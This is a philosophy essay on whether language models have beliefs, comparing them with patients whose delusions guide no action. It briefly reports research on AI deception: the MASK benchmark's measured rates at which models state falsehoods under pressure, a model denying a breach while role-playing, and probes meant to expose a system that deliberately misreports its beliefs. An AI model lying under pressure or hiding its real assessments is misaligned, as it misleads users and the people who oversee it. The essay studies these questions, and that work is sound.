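This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but it does not show that internal evidence can never separate belief from acceptance. A researcher could train probes on cases in which a model accepts a claim for the sake of a task while its other outputs indicate that it takes the claim to be false. Friedman and Duede fairly say that designing these cases would be a research project in its own right. The researcher would first have to sort the cases by behaviour, which supports their claim that internal methods need behavioural evidence.

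Smolin and Wilder's data include a test of roughly the kind Friedman and Duede want. Their prompts varied how much the model stood to gain from a bet and how bad a missed diagnosis would be. If the model had merely accepted a probability to suit each task, the underlying probability should have changed with the stakes. For the strongest models, a single probability predicted the decisions well across all the stakes. We would expect this of a belief, although the stakes were only described in the prompts.

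Another way to separate the two is to give a model a false belief and see how much it affects the model's other answers. According to Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, Slocum and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply a model believed artificial facts that researchers had edited into it, by testing how robust those facts were and how well they generalised. A model that repeats an implanted fact only when asked about it directly would resemble the patient whose delusion comes up only in interviews. If the fact also affected the model's answers to questions that never mention it, and the model kept to it when challenged, the fact would be much harder to dismiss as something the model has merely learned to recite.

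Behavioural evidence can also mislead, because a system that deliberately misreports its beliefs could make decisions that match its reports. Internal evidence is most useful here. If a model's reports and decisions all indicated that a shop was honest, but a well-tested internal representation indicated that it was fraudulent, we would have some reason to suspect deception. We would first need to have seen that representation guide the model's behaviour in cases where the model had no reason to deceive.

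### Short tasks and imaginary stakes

In nearly all these experiments, the model makes one decision about one case and the conversation ends. Smolin and Wilder name longer tasks as an important subject for future work. An agent that investigates a shop may give its warning early and reach the payment page many steps later, after reading a lot of other text. If half the variation in a stated probability can come from a few paragraphs of reasoning, an agent's degree of belief could change a lot over such a task. An order that contradicts the warning might then reflect a change of belief, a failure to act on a belief the agent still has, or noise. To tell which, researchers would have to measure the agent's belief at several points during the task.

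The stakes were imaginary as well. Pal and colleagues told their models that no real money would change hands, Smolin and Wilder offered points, and no patient's treatment depended on the diagnoses. This matters because stakes affect whether people act on their beliefs and help to distinguish belief from acceptance. When an agent spends a user's money, the consequences are real but fall on the user. It is unclear what would count as a high stake for the agent itself.

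Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The sceptic could reasonably point to a kidney disease calculator that turns a patient's age, weight and blood pressure into a probability, connected to a rule that accepts any bet with a positive expected value. That probability would predict the system's decisions perfectly, but few people would say the system believes the patient is ill.

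But the calculator works only for kidneys, and only with bets in the format its designer expected. The strongest models gave consistent answers about kidneys, werewolves and psychology experiments, whether they were given bets, thresholds or costs, all described in ordinary English. For an interpretationist, that breadth is a large part of the difference between a gauge and a believer. A sceptic could still ask for the same consistency over a long task with real stakes. If that would not be enough either, the objection has little to do with action and probably rests on the model's lack of needs or of conscious experience.

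## What the delusion debate implies for machine belief

The kidney disease calculator and the man with the ice cream are nearly opposite cases. The calculator's probability guides everything it does, yet few people would say that it believes anything. The man obviously believes many things, but his claim about the CIA agents guides almost nothing he does apart from talking. It may seem to follow that machines that only produce talk can have beliefs if his claim is a belief, and cannot if it is not.

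### Two arguments from patients to machines

The permissive argument uses delusions to defend machine belief:

1. Some delusions that do not guide action are beliefs.
2. So a state can be a belief without guiding action.
3. So a machine may have beliefs even if nothing it asserts guides its actions.

The restrictive argument uses them against it:

1. A patient who asserts a claim but does not act accordingly does not believe it.
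2. The same standard applies to machines.
3. So a machine that asserts a claim but does not act accordingly does not believe it.

Both arguments are reconstructions that join two separate debates. Noordhof, for example, defends the view that delusions are beliefs but mentions robots only in passing, as one possible kind of believer. The closest published work is more cautious. Schwitzgebel applies one dispositional account to both patients and robots, and Shevlin uses Egan's treatment of the Capgras delusion as a template for describing language models in graded terms. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) borrows only the psychiatric term, which it applies to models' factual errors.

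The permissive argument is weaker than it looks, because "guide action" can mean several things. Bayne and Pacherie think that a patient who does not act on his delusion still has a disposition to act, which something blocks. If they are right, a belief may still require that disposition even when it does not show in action, and the argument does not help show that a machine without one has beliefs. Miyazono requires a function instead of a disposition, and Clutton requires conscious judgement. Each account drops one condition but relies on another that a machine would have to meet. Even if the permissive argument succeeded, it would only remove the objection that a machine cannot have beliefs because it does not act on them, and would give no reason to think that it has any.

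The restrictive argument, that belief must guide action, needs an exception for people with a good excuse for not acting, such as paralysis. With that exception, it applies fairly well to an agent that calls a shop a fraud and then orders from it. It applies less well to a text-only model, which has an excuse for not acting in other ways because it can only produce text.

### One belief or a whole believer

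When we ask whether the man believes in the agents, we already know that he has other beliefs, such as that the kiosk sells ice cream and that the door leads outside. We only want to know what kind of state underlies one of his claims. We cannot assume other beliefs in a language model, because we are asking whether it has any beliefs at all.

Noordhof takes from functionalism a distinction between the core and total realisation of a belief. The core realisation is whatever plays the belief's causal role. The total realisation also includes the minimal conditions for there to be a mind that the state belongs to. A person with a delusion meets those conditions whether or not the delusion is a belief, so Noordhof can concentrate on the causal role. A machine, however, might have a state with much the same role but no mind for it to belong to, in which case the state would not be a belief.

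Bortolotti's parity defence, that ordinary beliefs also fail to guide action, depends on everyone agreeing that people have ordinary beliefs. Language models have no agreed beliefs, so their defenders have to compare them with people. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues do this in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), in reply to critics who deny that models have some mental capacity because they fail at slight variations of a task. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody infers that people cannot understand questions. Early or small language models often made the same mistake.

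That is a fair reply to a critic who treats one failure as decisive. But it only defends a presumption that models have minds, which needs separate support. Grzankowski and colleagues base this presumption on a pen pal example. They argue that if we had written to someone for a lifetime, we would be sure they had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to change our view just because they turned out to be a machine. A sceptic can answer that learning how the letters were produced is a good reason to reconsider, and the Moses question doesn't settle whether it is.

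Excuses are similarly limited, because they need support from other evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as letters. This is a good excuse, since we can check how the software divides words, but we accept it because we also have other evidence that the model can count. An excuse for a machine that never acts on what it asserts would likewise need other evidence that the machine takes anything to be true.

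Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a bolder argument for attributing beliefs to language models. On this view, we reliably recognise when someone answers a question, and we say just as naturally that a language model has answered one. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so anyone who accepts that the model answers should accept that it has them too. But "answer" also has a weaker sense, in which a ticket machine answers a question about the fare when we press the right button, even though it has no beliefs about trains. A defender of this view would have to show that language models answer in the stronger sense, which sceptics deny.

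The gap is narrower for interpretationists, who attribute beliefs and desires to a system as a whole. Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief predicts a strong model's reports and decisions in three unrelated domains. For interpretationists, this is direct evidence that the model has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder themselves present "belief" as a useful description and leave open whether it is more than that. Their evidence does not depend on claims about delusions, and it supports machine belief much better than the permissive argument does.

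The gap also limits the restrictive argument. We doubt that the man in hospital believes his accusation partly because he eats the food, which suggests he believes it is safe. If an agent's order similarly suggests that it believes the shop is honest, then the agent has at least one belief. If the agent has no beliefs, the order is not evidence of what it really thinks, and the warning and the order are just two outputs that conflict. In either case, one failure to act on a warning cannot show that a machine has no beliefs.

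### Missing tools and missing dispositions

A defender of machine belief might compare a text-only model to the paralysed woman who wants the glass of water by her bed. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that a person confined to text could still have beliefs. If the comparison holds, the model has a disposition to act, and its lack of tools is an excusing condition.

Whether a model without tools already has a disposition to act depends on what happens when someone supplies them. Suppose a model outputs that a shop is a fraud, and developers then connect it to a browser without training it further. If it avoids the shop as soon as it can place orders, it probably lacked only the opportunity. If its warnings have no effect on its orders until the developers have trained it for months, the training probably created the disposition. Strawson's rule that turning a thing into an agent cannot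 count as triggering a disposition it already had supports distinguishing these cases.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention Google's PaLM-E, which joined a language model to a robotic limb that can pick out a bag of potato chips on a counter. Systems like this show that a language model can be part of something that acts, but not that the model was disposed to fetch anything before it had the limb.

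If an agent already has tools, its order from the fraudulent shop has to be excused on other grounds. The warning may no longer have been in the text the model could process, or the user may have insisted on the purchase. Researchers can check both possibilities by reading the record and rerunning the task with the warning restored. This makes an agent's excuses easier to test than a patient's, because researchers can't rerun the patient's trip to the kiosk.

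Dutta's defence seems the easiest to apply to machines, because it requires only a disposition to endorse a claim and defend it in argument. A chatbot can defend almost anything, but it will often defend the opposite just as readily if a user asks, so a defence written on request is poor evidence of endorsement. Better evidence would be a model that kept defending one side when nothing in the prompt favoured it and the user pushed back. Patients with delusions often persist like this despite considerable harm to themselves, but it is hard to say what a chatbot could lose by persisting.

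### What training can select for

On Miyazono's account, a delusion can be a belief even if it does not guide action, because it comes from mechanisms whose function is to produce and use beliefs. Natural selection gave human brains those functions. Training might give them to a machine, since it also keeps what works and changes what does not.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on how it was trained. Carrying information is not enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife but the snow has no beliefs. A belief also has truth as its standard of correctness. If I imagine that I am head chef at a French restaurant, my imagining is not defective for being false, but a belief with the same content would be. The initial training of a language model rewards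 only the prediction of text, so a false but simpler picture of the world would meet the standard set by that training if it predicted the text best. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world.

Developers usually train models further by having people rate the models' responses, and the raters can reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think this training can make truth the standard for a model's internal states and turn those states into beliefs. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument that this training gives internal states the function of representing the world because it selects them for contributing to accurate outputs.

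The argument is plausible, but raters can only reward what seems true to them, and they also reward responses for being helpful, concise or elegant. The selected function might therefore be to please people who care about truth among other things. Natural selection has a similar weakness, since it favors survival and not truth as such. But a false belief about a cliff can kill whoever holds it even if nobody notices the mistake, whereas a false response that fools every rater earns the full reward. Training on tasks with checkable results, such as programs that must run, is closer to natural selection in this respect, because a mistake can reduce the reward even if no rater notices it.

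Miyazono also requires a belief to have the function of guiding action. So a machine's state that guides no action could be a malfunctioning belief only if training had selected states of its kind for guiding what the system does. That is plausible for an agent whose developers rewarded it for completing tasks. Training could have selected a text-only model's states only for guiding text, so an idle state in such a model could be a malfunctioning belief only if producing text counts as action.

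### Consciousness and desire

Clutton's defence makes machine belief harder to establish. If believing a claim means being disposed to consciously judge that it is true, a patient can believe a delusion he never acts on, but a machine without consciousness cannot believe anything. Such a machine would lack beliefs whether it was a chatbot or an agent that acted perfectly on everything it asserted. Using Clutton's view in the permissive argument therefore replaces a question about action, which we can test, with one about machine consciousness, which we do not know how to settle.

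Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that belief does not require consciousness. They say that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. That does seem to be how we would talk to the aliens and plan around them. Clutton could reply that we would be assuming they were conscious, and that we would take back the word "belief" if we learned that they were not. The example is unlikely to persuade anyone who already holds Clutton's view.

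A system may also need desires to have beliefs. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, someone who believes a claim is disposed to do things that would get them what they want if that claim and their other beliefs were true. A system with no desires cannot have such a disposition, so by this definition it cannot have beliefs. Comparing the system to an apathetic patient does not solve this problem, because the patient has lost much of his motivation but still wants some things, while a machine may never have wanted anything.

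Having goals may be enough for a system. Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Desires require more, including a coherent set of goals that the system learns and uses in practical reasoning. Many agents built on language models arguably meet the condition for agency, but most get their goals from their designers and so lack desires in this sense.

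If Butlin is right, a state can guide action without desires. An agent with the goal of buying a cheap kettle can skip a shop because it represents the shop as fraudulent, whether or not it wants a kettle in the way a person does. The user's instruction selects the outcome, as desire does in the motivational formula. A philosopher who defines belief through desire can either count this goal as a thin kind of desire or deny that the agent believes anything about the shop. Counting it as a desire seems better, because the representation of the shop explains the agent's choice as a shopper's belief would. But this thin kind of desire may not explain everything that philosophers use desires to explain, such as why it is good for someone to get what they want.

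### The verdicts side by side

The table compares what the main accounts imply about three cases. In the inert delusion, a patient asserts and defends a claim but never otherwise acts on it. The agent acts on what it asserts across many tasks. The table's verdicts partly follow Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who find that such agents are believers according to most theories of belief.

| Account of belief | Inert delusion | Text-only model | Agent that acts consistently |
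|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to act and reason | Only if something blocks a disposition to act | Only if producing text counts as action and serves stable goals | Yes |
| Dispositions that include conscious experience (Schwitzgebel) | In-between | At most in-between, unless it is conscious | In-between, unless it is conscious |
| Representationalism | Yes, if his reasoning and planning can use the representation | Perhaps, on the same condition | Yes |
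| Interpretationism | Unclear, since his words and conduct conflict | Yes on a lenient test, unclear on a strict one | Yes |
| Motivational role within a mind (Noordhof) | Only with an excuse | Only if it has a mind and its lack of tools is an excuse | Yes, if it has a mind |
| Function (Miyazono) | Yes, if the mechanisms that use beliefs use it | Only if training selected for truth and text counts as action | Yes, if training selected for truth and action |
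| Conscious judgement (Clutton) | Yes | Only if it is conscious | Only if it is conscious |

A verdict on delusions leaves the verdict on machines surprisingly open. Each of these combinations is consistent:

- The inert delusion is a belief, but no machine has beliefs. Clutton could say this if machines are not conscious.
- The inert delusion is not a belief, but the consistent agent has beliefs. This suits anyone who thinks that belief requires a disposition to act and that the patient lacks one.
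- The inert delusion is a belief, and the text-only model has beliefs too. This suits anyone who thinks that a stable disposition to endorse a claim is enough.
- The inert delusion is not a belief, but the text-only model has beliefs. This sounds odd, but the patient acts against his claim and the model does not.

Some combinations of views need a further argument. A critic who says that the man in hospital does not believe his accusation, solely because he eats the food, cannot also say that an agent believes its warning about a shop it still orders from. A doxasticist who thinks that the man believes his delusion without being disposed to act on it cannot deny that text-only models have beliefs merely because they do not act. There may be other grounds for denying it, such as the models' lack of needs or of consciousness, but those grounds do not depend on whether belief must guide action.

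### Whether a machine can lie

These verdicts affect how we describe machines that say false things. A liar says something he believes to be false, so a system without beliefs cannot lie, though it can still mislead people. *Truthful AI* (2021) notes that we must describe an AI system's beliefs before we can describe its honesty, and that it was unclear what beliefs, if any, systems of that time had.

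Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure lying on a large scale. They wrote 1,500 examples, each with a checkable claim, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. They tested 30 models in four steps:

1. They give the model the prompt that puts it under pressure and record its statement.
2. They ask about the same claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions.
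3. If the neutral answers agree, they count them as the model's belief. If not, they record that the model has no belief.
4. They count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

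In this test, a belief is whatever a speaker says consistently. By that standard, the man in hospital believes that the nurses are poisoning him if he says so whenever someone asks calmly, whether or not he eats his dinner. A philosopher with a strict notion of belief would say that Ren and colleagues compare two kinds of statement, neither of which has to express a belief. Smolin and Wilder note that the benchmark assumes models have beliefs that researchers can elicit. Their results give this assumption some support, since strong models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well, but Smolin and Wilder did not pressure their models to say anything false.

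Double bookkeeping suggests another problem, since nobody calls the man a liar for saying his food is poisoned while apparently taking it to be safe. A lie also requires an intention to make someone accept the false statement. Ren and colleagues include this intention in their definition, but they try to build it into the scenarios rather than check for it in each response.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the prompt implies that there has. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. The benchmark would count the denial as a lie, but if the model was writing fiction, it was not lying.

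The researchers also found that a single line telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always brought it out of the characters in the benchmark's prompts. When they instead told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, and they suspect that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. This contrast fits well with Noordhof's idea that belief is the least context-sensitive state with the motivational role. The secret agent role ends when someone stops the game, as a child's pretend elephant does, while the claim to be Qwen persists through ordinary questioning. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it would be mistaken rather than dishonest when it said so.

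For someone whom a chatbot has misled about a medicine, it may not matter whether the chatbot lied. *AI Deception* (2023) makes the general point that society can anticipate the harm from AI falsehoods without first understanding the nature of AI beliefs. Whether the chatbot lied matters more to developers who have to fix the problem. Better information would help a model that gives a wrong dose because it has the wrong information, but not one that gives the right dose in neutral conditions and the wrong one under pressure. Developers can tell these cases apart by comparing outputs, even if they would rather not attribute beliefs to the model.

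### From belief to wellbeing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw a much larger conclusion from machine belief. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of observations, plans and goals. Their main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's beliefs and desires with English sentences in its memory, which the language model consults when planning the agent's day.

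Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On most leading theories, language agents have beliefs and desires.
2. On leading theories of wellbeing, satisfying one's desires is good for one, or knowledge and achievement are.
3. Anything that can have such a good can have wellbeing.
4. So there are good reasons to think that language agents have wellbeing.

They think this makes the conclusion likely enough that we should be very cautious about harming such systems, though they do not regard this as proof.

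The permissive argument would do little to show that language models alone have beliefs. It rests on agents that act, and its proponents doubt that language models alone have desires stable enough for agency. Double bookkeeping also shows why storing a sentence is not enough for belief. The man with the ice cream could have written "agents are waiting to kill me" in a diary and still gone to the kiosk. The sentences stored by the agents in Smallville are better candidates for beliefs because the agents' plans depend on them.

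A lenient notion of belief could make the argument too easy. Some philosophers count knowledge as good in itself, and knowledge is roughly true, well-supported belief. If consistent answers were enough for belief, a text-only model that reliably named the capital of France might have knowledge, and by the third premise it could have wellbeing. But using the word "belief" generously cannot create something we can harm. Anyone who adopts a lenient notion because it helps predict outputs therefore needs a further argument to use it in the first premise.

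Deflationists, who think it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models, reject the first premise. They can say that a programmer wrote the party into the agent's description and that the language model continued the story as its training on human writing led it to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar worry about characters in a novel, who also seem to act on beliefs and desires. They answer that a character, like a marionette, acts as it does because someone else has thought about that action. Nobody thought about each of the agent's invitations in advance. The agent differs from a marionette in this respect, but a deflationist can still say that an automatic process with no desires produced the invitations.

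One can also accept that artificial systems have beliefs and desires but deny that they have wellbeing. Many philosophers think that only conscious beings can have wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask us to imagine a being that behaves like a human but has no experiences, and then to give it a single unchanging experience of a white visual field. This experience seems to make no difference to whether satisfying its desires is good for it, so they doubt that wellbeing requires consciousness. But the example shows only that an irrelevant experience makes no difference. A critic can reply that wellbeing requires feeling something about the things one wants.

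Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn's example of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees shows why the distinction matters, since turning on another radio does not seem to make his life better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might consist in acting through ordinary reasoning towards one's goals, which a language agent could do. That would explain what is wrong with the radio compulsion, but it leaves out the appeal a party has for someone looking forward to it.

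Grzankowski and colleagues defend a middle position that fits these doubts. They think people's everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, because these states need not involve much, but that we should be more careful about attributing consciousness. On that view, the agent in Smallville could believe that the residents had accepted their invitations and want the party to go ahead, while it remained an open question whether cancelling the party would be bad for the agent.
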